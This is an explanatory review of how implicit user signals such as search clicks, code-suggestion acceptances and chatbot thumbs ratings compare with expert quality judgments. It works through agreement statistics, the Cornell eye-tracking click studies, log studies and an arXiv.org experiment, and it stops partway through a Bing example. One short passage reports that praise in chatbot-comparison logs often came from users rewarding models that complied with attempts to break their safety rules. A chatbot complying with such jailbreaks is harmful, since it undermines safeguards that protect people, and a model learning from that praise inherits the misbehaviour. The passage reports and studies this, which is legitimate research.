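# How well implicit user signals track expert judgments of output quality

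## User signals, expert judgments and how their agreement is measured

A user signal is any record of ordinary use that might indicate the quality of a system's output. Search engines log the results people click, code assistants log the suggestions programmers accept, and translation tools keep the corrections translators make to machine drafts. Shops and social networks let users rate translated text with stars. Chatbots offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and store what the user types next. Developers use these records to choose between versions of a system and to train new ones, assuming that they reflect quality.

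An expert judgment is an assessment by someone whom the evaluators chose and instructed to judge the output. It costs far more per item than an implicit user signal, so research groups and companies have checked whether the two lead to the same verdicts. Their findings range from close agreement to none, partly because the products differ and partly because "agreement" can mean several things.

### The signals and their appeal

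Most of these signals are implicit, meaning that people produce them while doing something else. People click a search result to read the page, and programmers accept a code suggestion to get on with the program. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Translators correct, or post-edit, a draft to deliver a usable text, and the amount of text they change can serve as a measure of how bad the draft was. Follow-up messages in a chat are the messiest of these signals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts them into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer was wrong, points this out and supplies the correction, or asks for something the answer left out.

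Users give star and thumb ratings on purpose, so Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, calls them explicit feedback. Developers still often group them with implicit signals because both come free from ordinary users. Like clicks, ratings come without instructions. Someone who taps four stars under a translated product title hasn't been told whether to judge the grammar, the accuracy or the product.

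User signals cost less than expert judgments. A platform that offers translations can get quick ratings from its users "for free", as Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) put it in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, whereas a professional translator charges for every text. Implicit signals are also much more plentiful than ratings. In *UXBench*, a benchmark drawn from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions for signs of dissatisfaction. Users clicked the dislike button 65 times, but repeated their question 10,337 times and rephrased it 4,773 times.

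Asking more people for ratings would disrupt their work, so some developers look for feedback in the conversation instead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline for a coding assistant in which a language model interprets each user reply as a verdict on the preceding answer. The model must quote the user as evidence and favor a neutral verdict when the reply is ambiguous. Many signals are ambiguous. For example, Hong and colleagues note that a user who shares an answer may be recommending it or complaining about it.

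### What counts as the right answer

Testing a signal requires a gold standard, which is whatever the study treats as the correct answer about quality. Expert judgments are the usual choice. For code, programmers can write unit tests, short programs that run the output and check the result. Experimenters can also damage a system on purpose, so that they already know which version is worse. Recent work often uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person, but researchers must then validate the judge too.

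Experts do not always know better than users. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' messages to an AI system, had annotators label the user's satisfaction rather than correctness, because correctness is extremely hard to assess without fully understanding the user's intent and task. Hong and colleagues go further and treat the user's reaction as the ground truth about user experience. Low agreement between users and experts may therefore mean that the signal is poor, or that it is a good measure of something the experts were not judging, such as satisfaction.

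### Reliability, validity, noise and bias

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Noise, or random error, lowers reliability but shrinks when many observations are averaged. Bias, or systematic error, remains after averaging.

Nguyen and colleagues examined how noisy individual ratings are, using scores that crowd workers gave machine translations on a scale up to 100. A translation with an average score of 50 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80 from a single rater, while very good and very bad translations drew a narrower spread. The researchers also modelled bias, using raters who are harsh or generous across the board. A harsh rater might turn a true score s, between 0 and 1, into s², and a generous one might turn it into √s. This kind of bias distorts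 the average but doesn't change the ranking, since a translation worth 0.6 still scores above one worth 0.5 under either rule. Bias does more damage when it favours some outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, as when people click whatever is at the top of a list.

Human judges often disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Kreutzer reports a study of university students fluent in German and English, in which sixteen rated 800 translations on a five-point scale and fourteen compared the same translations in pairs. Some items appeared twice. Agreement between raters (inter-annotator agreement) was 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised the five-point figure to 0.28. The students were not especially consistent with themselves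 either, reaching 0.40 for the ratings and 0.51 for the comparisons on repeated items. Three bilingual experts who rated translated product titles for eBay reached only 0.12 on a related coefficient.

### Kappa, rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose that users and experts each approve or reject the same 100 outputs.

| | Experts approve | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users approve | 74 | 16 | 90 |
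| Users reject | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two sides give the same verdict on 74 + 4 outputs, so raw agreement is 78%. But two parties who approved 90% and 80% of the outputs at random, without looking at them, would already agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the parties cover:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.15

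A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reject 20 of the 100 outputs, and the users also reject four of those 20. Raw agreement is 78%. Users who approved everything would have reached 80%, but with a kappa of zero. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled chat messages by the type of feedback they contained and reached kappas between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on how fine the categories were.

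Kappa can mislead because it depends on the mix of good and bad items. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case in which two examiners gave the same verdict, fit for breeding or not, on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the shared verdicts to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, with raw agreement unchanged. User ratings are often lopsided in the same way, so kappas from products with very different approval rates are hard to compare.

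Stars, edit counts and click rates come in degrees, so it is natural to ask whether users and experts rank things in the same order. A rank correlation replaces every score with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks match, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all possible pairs for which the two sides agree on which member is better. If experts rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and users rank them B, A, C, E, D, the two sides disagree on two of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E, so pairwise accuracy is 80%. Spearman's rank correlation happens to be 0.8 as well. Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of disagreeing pairs from the share of agreeing pairs, is 0.6.

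*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) gives the conversion tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. Random guessing scores 50% on accuracy and zero on tau, so an accuracy of 60% is a tau of only 0.2. Ties complicate the count. Whole systems almost never tie, as *Ties Matter* (2023) observes, but single outputs rated on a five-star scale often do. Versions of tau handle ties differently, and the yearly machine translation workshop that the paper examines has used more than one version.

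### The ceiling that noise imposes, and what averaging repairs

Even a valid signal will correlate poorly with experts if either side is noisy. The attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman, gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of judges)

A correlation is the covariance of two measurements divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a paper about protein levels in yeast, explains that random errors cancel out in the covariance but inflate the standard deviations, which lowers the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8, the signal's reliability is 0.5 and the judges' reliability is 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.31. Even a signal whose true correlation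 with quality was perfect would reach only 0.39 at the same reliabilities, so 0.31 doesn't show that users hardly notice quality. Judges' reliability can also be lower than 0.3, given what Kreutzer measured.

The formula assumes that users' errors and experts' errors are independent. If fluent but wrong translations fool both groups, the observed correlation comes out too high instead.

Dividing 0.31 by √0.15 reverses the formula and recovers 0.8. In practice the reliabilities are also estimates, and the corrected value can vary widely. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

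Collecting signals on more outputs does not raise the ceiling. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the point that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen the gap. A study of a million translations with one rating each would estimate the figure of 0.31 very precisely, and it would still be 0.31. What helps is several ratings of the same output. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n ratings:

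reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single user rating has a reliability of r = 0.1, which is close to pure noise, the average of 50 ratings has a reliability of 5 / 5.9, or about 0.85. In the earlier example, where the true correlation is 0.8 and the judges' reliability is 0.3, averaging 50 ratings raises the expected correlation from 0.14 to 0.40. Unlimited user ratings would raise it only to 0.44 because the judges' reliability limits it, so the next improvement has to come from hiring more experts per item.

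Averaging ratings reduces error because each rating's error is independent of the others. Suppose instead that users add a star to any translation shown beside an attractive photograph. If all 50 raters see the same photograph, their average will be a full star too high. Their agreement on the extra star also raises the measured reliability. A signal can therefore be highly reliable but invalid, and collecting more data will make it look more trustworthy without removing the bias.

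### Single outputs and whole systems

Developers usually want to know which of two systems to release, so they average scores over thousands of outputs. Machine translation researchers therefore distinguish segment-level agreement, measured on individual translations, from system-level agreement, measured on systems' average scores. Averaging cancels noise, so a signal that is nearly useless on single outputs can still rank systems correctly. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so a biased signal can rank systems wrongly even if it agrees well with experts on single outputs.

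A made-up case shows both. System A gives a better answer than system B on 52% of tasks. One signal identifies the better answer 60% of the time, and its errors are random. It favours A in 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 50.4% of comparisons. About 60,000 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from chance, and a popular product can collect those quickly. A second signal identifies the better answer 95% of the time, but all its errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A's share drops from 52% to 47%. The second signal therefore ranks the worse system first however much data the developers collect, even though it is far more accurate on single outputs.

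*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) checks LLM judges of search results against human judgments, using kappa for single relevance judgments and Kendall's tau for the order of systems. The LLM judges placed every ranker built on a language model above a group of rankers of another type, the exact reverse of the human order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) lists other work in which agreement on single judgments diverged from agreement on system order. It also cites a more reassuring result from text ranking, where disagreements are concentrated in pairs with small quality gaps, which limits the harm they do to the overall ranking.

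### Who leaves a signal, and on which outputs

A log contains signals only from users who left one. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy their users, that satisfied users click thumbs up on one answer in 100, and that dissatisfied users click thumbs down on four in 100. The log then holds eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down. Its approval rate is 50%, although 80% of the answers satisfied their users, and the rate would still be 50% with a million answers.

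The distortion may be larger in practice. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people who click thumbs are mostly either very pleased or very annoyed, and a plain average of their ratings can miss the true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. This bias is hard to correct statistically without some knowledge of who clicks. In the paper's tests on simulated feedback, every model with only weak prior assumptions missed the true average by 22 to 33 points.

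Ratings from self-selected users can still be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the thumbs users gave to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were positive: 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The paper warns that these users are self-selected and that the rates do not carry over to general traffic, but it does rely on trends within the sample. That is reasonable as long as users' clicking habits stay the same. If the number of answers that satisfied users in the example above fell from 800 to 600, the log would show six thumbs up and 16 down, or 27% approval. That figure would be too low, but the log would correctly show that satisfaction had fallen.

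Signals also cover only a selection of outputs. Users cannot click a search result that the engine never displayed. Praise in chat logs is skewed in a more unusual way. In data from a site for comparing chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that drew praise came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. A model trained to imitate praised answers would therefore be trained partly on answers that broke those rules.

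### Four ways to test a signal

The most direct test is to have experts label outputs that already have a user signal, then calculate a kappa or a correlation between the labels and the signals. Disagreement among the experts limits how high this figure can be, so a low figure is hard to interpret until several experts have labeled the same items and the researchers have worked out how reliable the labels are. The comparison excludes outputs on which no user left a signal.

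Experimenters can test a signal without experts by deliberately making the system worse for some users and checking whether the signal falls. One group did this with the search engine of arXiv.org, an archive of scientific papers. A signal that stays flat or rises fails the test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because deliberate damage tends to be crude, and a signal that falls in response to it may still not reflect the small differences between two serious candidates for release.

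Experimenters can isolate a bias by randomly varying how an output is presented while keeping the output the same. For example, they can swap the first two search results for a random half of users. If clicks stay with the top position instead of following the page, they have measured position bias, the tendency to click a result because of where it appears. Nobody has to judge the page's quality, because the page is the same in both positions. But the experiment can reveal only biases caused by the aspects of presentation that the experimenters chose to vary.

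Developers can also test a signal by training one copy of a system on it and a second copy on the same outputs with the signal values shuffled among them, then scoring both copies on the gold standard. Shuffling keeps the texts and the overall spread of ratings but breaks the link between each rating and its text, so if the first copy consistently scores higher, the advantage must come from information in the signal. Kreutzer ran this test with simulated feedback on translated product titles, using BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The system started at 28.38 BLEU and reached 30.19 after training on the intact feedback, compared with 28.20 after training on the shuffled feedback. Without the shuffled run, one could have attributed the gain to further training on product titles alone. If training on real feedback does no better than training on its shuffled copy, the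 training method might be at fault, but a simulated run that succeeds with the same method makes that much less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues used simulated ratings to find out which flaws hurt training most. Noise as large as that of real raters cut the improvement by about 30%, while most degrees of harshness or generosity cut it by at most 10%. But the simulated harsh and generous raters kept the translations in the same order, so the result does not extend to biases that rank a worse output above a better one.

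## Clicks on Google results compared with relevance judges: the Cornell eye-tracking study

Some early attempts to train search engines on clicks treated each click as an endorsement of the page. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption at Cornell University in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They recorded what students looked at before clicking and had other people judge the same results. Their 2007 paper, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, refined the analysis and extended it to series of queries. A click alone was a poor measure of a page's relevance. But when a student skipped one result and clicked a lower one, the judges also preferred the clicked result about four times in five.

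### Students, eye tracker and altered rankings

The first phase of the study had 34 undergraduates and the second had 22. All answered the same ten questions, starting from Google. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They wrote their own queries and could rephrase them as often as they liked. They knew the study was about web search, but not that the researchers were mainly interested in the results page.

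A camera-based eye tracker followed the students' gaze. Each result had an abstract made up of a title, a text snippet and a web address. The researchers counted an abstract as viewed if the student's gaze rested on it at least once, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Technical problems left them with usable eye data for 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

In the second phase, a server between the students and Google controlled the order of the results. It showed one randomly chosen group the normal ranking, a second group the same ranking with the top two results swapped, and a third group the whole page in reverse order. It also removed advertisements and saved copies of the pages. None of the students suspected manipulation when the researchers asked them afterwards.

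Five people who had not taken part as searchers judged the results, and their judgments served as the gold standard. Each judge saw the abstracts from a results page, usually ten, in random order and typed a number beside each one to show how promising it looked. Only the order of the numbers mattered, and equal numbers meant a tie. The judges received detailed instructions and examples, but the researchers deliberately avoided trained relevance assessors because they wanted to know how good explicit feedback from regular users could be.

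When two judges each preferred one of two abstracts, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 82.5% in the second phase, perhaps because the judges had to order the results of all of a student's queries on a question together. They also ordered the full pages behind those results, and agreed on 86.4% of pairs. All three figures exclude ties, so chance agreement is 50%.

### Position changes what a click means

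Relevance clearly affected the students' clicks in a crude test that deliberately worsened the ranking by reversing it. Joachims and colleagues report that the average clicked result moved from position 2.66 to 4.03 and that clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

Position also affected clicks. Students looked at the first two abstracts almost equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether the quality of Google's first result explained this, the researchers sorted the results pages by which of the top two abstracts the judges preferred. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

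| Ranking shown | More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

Under the normal ranking, students picked the better result 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only two times out of seven when it came second. If they had considered only relevance, they would have picked it equally often in either position, and a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

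Students also favoured the first result when the ranking was swapped, which put Google's top result second. They picked the better result 15 times out of 16 when it came first and seven times out of 17 when it came second. This addresses the objection that Google's first result, when it is better, may be much better, whereas a second result that beats the first may do so only narrowly. When the judges saw no difference between the two results, students picked the first 20 times and the second four times across both rankings.

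In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's ranking, and they named the effect trust bias. By 2007 they claimed only that position influences clicks and offered trust as a conjecture. The later wording fits the evidence better. In the first phase, the eye tracker recorded a look at the second abstract before only 56.8% of clicks on the first result. For some of the remaining clicks, students may have taken the first result that looked good enough without comparing it with others. Trust and haste inflate the top result's click count in the same way, so a click log cannot distinguish them.

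*In Google we trust*, a companion paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues on the Cornell team, also found that students favoured higher links even when the abstracts were less relevant. About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when shown first and about 55% when shown second. Position still had a significant effect, but relevance had a much larger one. This result probably overstates how independent of Google's ranking searchers have become. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information science, and they rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, when they might have wanted to justify their clicks.

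### The surrounding results matter too

Joachims and colleagues also identified a quality-of-context bias, meaning that a click depends on what else is on the page. To measure it, they averaged the ranks that the judges had given the clicked abstracts, where 1 was the most relevant. The average was 2.10 under the normal ranking and 2.45 under the reversed one, so students who saw the worse ranking clicked on less relevant results.

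The experiment does not cleanly separate this effect from position bias. Reversing a page leaves the same ten results on it and moves the weakest to the top. Students who favoured high positions would click on weaker results even if the rest of the page had no influence on them. Either way, a click on a bad page is weaker evidence of relevance than a click on a good page. Two search engines could get equal numbers of clicks even if one shows worse results. Experimenters can reduce this problem by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers in one list.

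### Comparing clicked results with skipped ones

Joachims and colleagues therefore asked whether a clicked result was better than one the student had passed over, rather than whether it was good. They took the idea from the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what consumers value from what they choose among the available options.

Suppose that a page lists seven links and a user clicks on the first, third and fifth:

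**1** 2 **3** 4 **5** 6 7

The user probably read link 2 and decided against it before clicking link 3. That suggests that link 3 is more relevant than link 2 and, by the same reasoning, that link 5 is more relevant than links 2 and 4. These three preferences follow from a rule the researchers call "Click > Skip Above", which treats each clicked link as more relevant than every unclicked link above it. The rule yields no preferences for link 1, which has nothing above it, or for links 6 and 7, which the user may never have seen.

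The eye data support the assumption that people have read the results they skip, though not perfectly. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and at the first in 73.9%. These figures are probably somewhat too low, since the tracker also missed some looks at the results students clicked.

The rule deals with both biases. Position bias draws clicks to higher-ranked results, but the rule counts only cases where a user skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one. It also compares results only with others on the same page, so the page's overall quality does not matter.

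The researchers tried several variants. "Last Click > Skip Above" uses only the user's final click. "Click > Skip Previous" compares a clicked link only with an unclicked link immediately above it. "Click > Earlier Click" rates a clicked link as better than those clicked before it, and "Click > No-Click Next" rates a clicked link as better than an unclicked one immediately below it. The next table shows how often each rule agreed with a judge who had a preference, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. In the example, the user clicked links 3, 1 and 5, in that order.

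| Rule | Preferences in the example | Abstracts, first phase | Abstracts, second phase | Full pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 3>2, 5>2, 5>4 | 80.8% ± 3.6 | 83.1% ± 4.4 | 78.2% ± 5.6 |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 5>2, 5>4 | 83.1% ± 3.8 | 83.8% ± 4.6 | 80.9% ± 5.1 |
| Click > Skip Previous | 3>2, 5>4 | 82.3% ± 7.3 | 81.6% ± 9.5 | 80.7% ± 9.6 |
| Click > Earlier Click | 1>3, 5>3, 5>1 | 67.2% ± 12.3 | 46.9% ± 13.9 | 64.3% ± 15.4 |
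| Click > No-Click Next | 1>2, 3>4, 5>6 | 84.1% ± 4.9 | 70.4% ± 8.0 | 67.4% ± 8.2 |
| Agreement between judges | | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

"Click > Skip Above" matched the judges on 80.8% of pairs in the first phase, while the judges agreed with each other on 89.5%. The judges' errors account for part of the gap to 100%. If two judges err independently and each orders a pair correctly with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 89.5% implies that each judge is right about 94% of the time. The click rule must be right on about 85% of pairs to match such a judge on 80.8% of them. The same calculation for full pages gives about 93% for a judge and 83% for the rule. These estimates assume that the pairs the rule covers were as easy to judge as the others, which nobody checked.

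Altering the ranking did not produce a statistically significant change in the rule's accuracy on abstracts, which was 88.0% for the normal order, 79.6% for the swapped order and 83.0% for the reversed order.

### A rule that fails and a rule that flatters

In the second phase, "Click > Earlier Click" agreed with the judges of abstracts 46.9% of the time, which is about chance level. The idea behind it is plausible, since someone who returns to the results page and clicks again was presumably not satisfied. Agreement was 75.0% under the normal ranking but only 28.6% under the reversed one. Joachims and colleagues suspect that students who saw the reversed ranking read more abstracts before their first click, so that click was already well informed.

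The rule did better, at 64.3%, when the judges saw full pages. This may be because a misleading abstract can attract the user's first click, and the user then sees the page, goes back and chooses a better result. The same abstract would mislead a judge who hadn't seen the page. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, because students seldom clicked more than one result and the confidence intervals are very wide.

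"Click > No-Click Next" has the opposite problem. Its 84.1% in the first phase is the highest of the five rules, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the first result without reading anything. Those clicks would always generate the preference "1 over 2", and Google had usually put the better result first. Part of the rule's accuracy therefore comes from Google's ranking. The rule also always confirms the existing order, so a search engine trained on it alone would not learn to change its ranking.

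The reversed ranking provides a fairer test because its order is usually wrong. The rule's accuracy there was 70.0%, significantly better than chance, so clicks contain some information about the next result down. But this is well below the rule's 84.1% accuracy on the normal ranking.

The same reasoning makes "Click > Skip Above" more impressive. A user who always clicked only the second result, without reading, would generate the preference "2 over 1", which would be right 37.6% of the time. The rule reached 80.8% even though every preference it generated contradicted Google's order.

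### Pages that yield no preference

The rule's main gap is that it produces no preference when a user clicks only the top result, because there is no skipped result above the click. Students clicked the top result more than any other, so many successful searches contributed nothing. The rule produced an average of 1.37 preferences per query, but one click far down the page can produce several.

The preferences therefore come from results pages that the user thought were in the wrong order. They can help correct a ranking, but they can't be used to measure how often it was right. They are also awkward training data because every preference contradicts the existing order, so a learning algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing each list.

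Clicks also provide no judgment on searches where the student clicked nothing, which made up about 40% of the queries in the second phase. When a student clicked nothing, rephrased the query and then clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues assumed that the student had read and rejected the top two results of the first query. For example, if someone searched for "oed", clicked nothing, and then clicked a result for "oxford english dictionary", they counted that result as a better answer to "oed" than the top two. These preferences agreed with the judges of full pages 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% rate at which the judges agreed with one another.

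The baseline for this figure is again higher than chance, because students learned to write better queries as they went along. The top result of a later query was judged more relevant than that of an earlier one in 69.4% of cases, regardless of clicks. The clicks account for the improvement from roughly that level to 84.5%.

### Few students and an old results page

The second phase compared three rankings with only 22 students. Of the 16 with usable eye data, six saw the normal ranking and five saw each of the other two. The margin of error for the accuracy of "Click > Skip Above" is almost ten percentage points under the normal ranking and almost nine under the swapped one. The strategy could therefore have been moderately less accurate under the swapped ranking, even though the difference was not significant.

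Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each preference were independent. In the example above, the preferences 5 over 2 and 5 over 4 both depend on one click. The researchers acknowledge this problem for preferences from the same query. Preferences from the same student may also resemble each other.

Most of the judgments are of abstracts, which is what students see when they decide whether to click, but searchers care about the page itself. In the second phase, judging pages instead of abstracts lowered the agreement of "Click > Skip Above" from 83.1% to 78.2%. The drop was not significant, but agreement also fell slightly for most of the other rules. Comparing clicks with judgments of abstracts alone can overstate how well clicks track quality, because an attractive abstract for a useless page can mislead both the searcher and the judge.

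The students were young, educated and experienced with search engines, and they saw a plain list of ten links. Today's results pages often begin with an AI-written answer. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people simulated Google pages with such answers. On average, they looked at the AI overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links combined for 14.8 seconds. Clicks on the links still declined with rank, much as in older studies, but a page without clicks may now mean that the user found the answer in the overview.

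### The skip rule on 3,500 real queries

A year after the first Cornell paper, Agichtein, Brill and colleagues at Microsoft tested the rule outside the laboratory in *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences* (2006). They sampled 3,500 queries from the logs of a major search engine, with user behaviour from more than 120,000 searches. Trained judges had rated the top ten results for each query on a six-point scale.

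Position bias was clear here too. Even when the first relevant result was in second place, many users clicked the irrelevant one above it. Only 62.7% of the preferences produced by "Click > Skip Above" matched the judges', far below the 80.8% at Cornell. The rule correctly recovered just 8% of the judges' preferences, which is consistent with its producing no preferences from clicks at the top of the page.

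The skip rule applies only where a user passed over a higher result and clicked a lower one, so it always contradicts the displayed order. If it agreed with the judges on 62.7% of those pairs, the displayed order was wrong on most of them, and the clicks added information that the ranking lacked. The search engine's own ranking agreed with the judges on 62.5% of pairs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different pairs.

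The study does not establish why accuracy fell so far. Both the users and the judges differed from those in the Cornell study, where students worked on set questions and laypeople ordered abstracts. Agichtein and colleagues attribute the drop to the inconsistency of individual users, and their results support this at least partly. When they pooled the clicks of many users and subtracted the number expected at each position, agreement rose to 71.7% with the same share of preferences recovered. It was higher still for queries with at least 20 clicks. A model that also used behaviour after the click, such as time spent on the page, recovered 43% of the judges' preferences, and 67% of its predictions were correct.

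### Raw clicks as a substitute for judges

Kamps, Koolen and Trotman (2009), in *Comparative Analysis of Clicks and Judgments for IR Evaluation*, tested the effect of counting every clicked page as relevant, despite the Cornell warning. They started from INEX, an evaluation campaign in which research groups submit search rankings and assessors judge the results. The documents came from Wikipedia, and the assessors had found an average of 69 relevant articles for each of 70 search topics.

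The researchers then built two substitutes from search logs. Clicks from Microsoft's MSN search engine gave an average of 1.16 Wikipedia articles per query for 50 queries, and web traffic from a New Zealand high school gave 2.39 per query for 138 queries. The school log also included pages students reached by following links after the search.

The question was whether clicks would put the 163 submitted rankings in the same order as the assessors did. Kendall's tau was 0.30 for the MSN clicks and 0.36 for the school clicks. The paper describes these values as agreement on 30% and 36% of pairs, which would be worse than guessing. By the conversion given earlier, they correspond to about 65% and 68%. That is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a search engine, especially among the best candidates. Only three of the assessors' top ten were also in the top ten by school clicks. None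 was in the top ten by MSN clicks, and the assessors had ranked the best of those ten 25th.

One cause is that a general search engine tends to show the Wikipedia article whose title matches the query and to omit other relevant articles or rank them low. On average, a word from the query appeared in the titles of 95% of the articles clicked on MSN, 51% of those in the school log and 6% of those the assessors found relevant. A system evaluated on MSN clicks therefore gets credit for finding the article with the obvious title, while the assessors also gave credit for finding the other 68 relevant articles.

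The two sets of clicks agreed with each other much better than with the assessors, with a tau of 0.78. A shared bias could explain this, but so could the overlap in queries, since nearly all the MSN queries were also in the school log. The assessors worked on different topics, which campaign participants had written for the purpose. Because Kamps and colleagues never compared clicks and judgments on the same queries, some of the disagreement may come from the topics. They also did not test the skip rule. Their result counts against treating clicks as complete lists of relevant pages, a use the Cornell researchers had also advised against.

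## When search results get worse: arXiv.org, Bing and Yahoo

Search companies often need to know only whether a new ranking is better than the old one, which they can learn without judging individual pages. The obvious method is to show each version to a different group of users and compare totals, such as clicks per search. In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested this method on arXiv.org's search engine by deliberately making the results worse. None of the eight usage statistics they tracked reliably reflected the damage. Clicks did identify the better version when the researchers mixed results from two versions in one list.

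### Eight statistics that missed the damage

The team compared two sets of three rankers, each starting with the site's hand-tuned ranker. In the first set, a second ranker gave no special weight to fields such as title and author, and a third randomly shuffled the second ranker's top results. In the other set, one ranker swapped two of the top five papers with papers further down the page, and another swapped four.

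They also wrote down how they expected each statistic to move as the results got worse.

| Statistic | Expected change | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches without a click | Up | More pages have nothing worth opening |
| Share of searches followed by another search | Up | More users have to rephrase |
| Queries per session | Up | More users have to rephrase |
| Clicks per query | Down | Fewer results are relevant |
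| 1 ÷ position of the highest click | Down | The top results are worse |
| Average of 1 ÷ position over all clicks | Down | Users have to look further down |
| Time to first click | Up | Good results are harder to find |
| Time to last click | Down | Fewer results are worth opening |

None of the eight statistics reliably put the rankers in the right order at the sample sizes the site could provide. A busier site would have had less noise, so the experiment doesn't prove that the statistics are uninformative. But several of them are ambiguous however much data a site collects. A user may click once because the first result was perfect, or click five times because the first four were useless. A second query may mean that the first one failed, or that its results taught the user a better term.

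Scholer, Shokouhi and colleagues (2008), in *Using Clicks as Implicit Judgments*, found much the same in a laboratory. They gave people search results of different quality, as measured by standard retrieval metrics, and recorded how often and how far down the page they clicked. Both measures varied significantly between people and between topics, but not systematically with quality. Clicks were also a poor guide to the relevance of individual pages, since people often clicked a result and then did not confirm that it was relevant.

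This seems to conflict with the Cornell study, in which students clicked lower on the page, and less often, when the researchers reversed Google's ranking. But reversal is an unusual way to worsen search results, because it moves the best ones to the bottom of the page, where determined searchers can still find and click them. When a ranker finds weaker pages, there are no good results at the bottom to draw clicks there.

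Differences between people and topics help explain the failure at arXiv.org, because they add noise to the comparison when two groups of users each see a different ranker.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

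Bing's executives measured long-term progress by the company's share of all searches and its revenue, so the broken version was a clear success by those standards. Both rose because people who got poor results had to search again and found the advertisements beside the results more attractive by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

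They explain the conflict by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. In the following made-up example, a fault forces users to search 10% more often in each session.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
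|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working ranker | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Faulty ranker, during the test | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Faulty ranker, after users lose patience | 900 | 8 | 2.2 | 15,840 |

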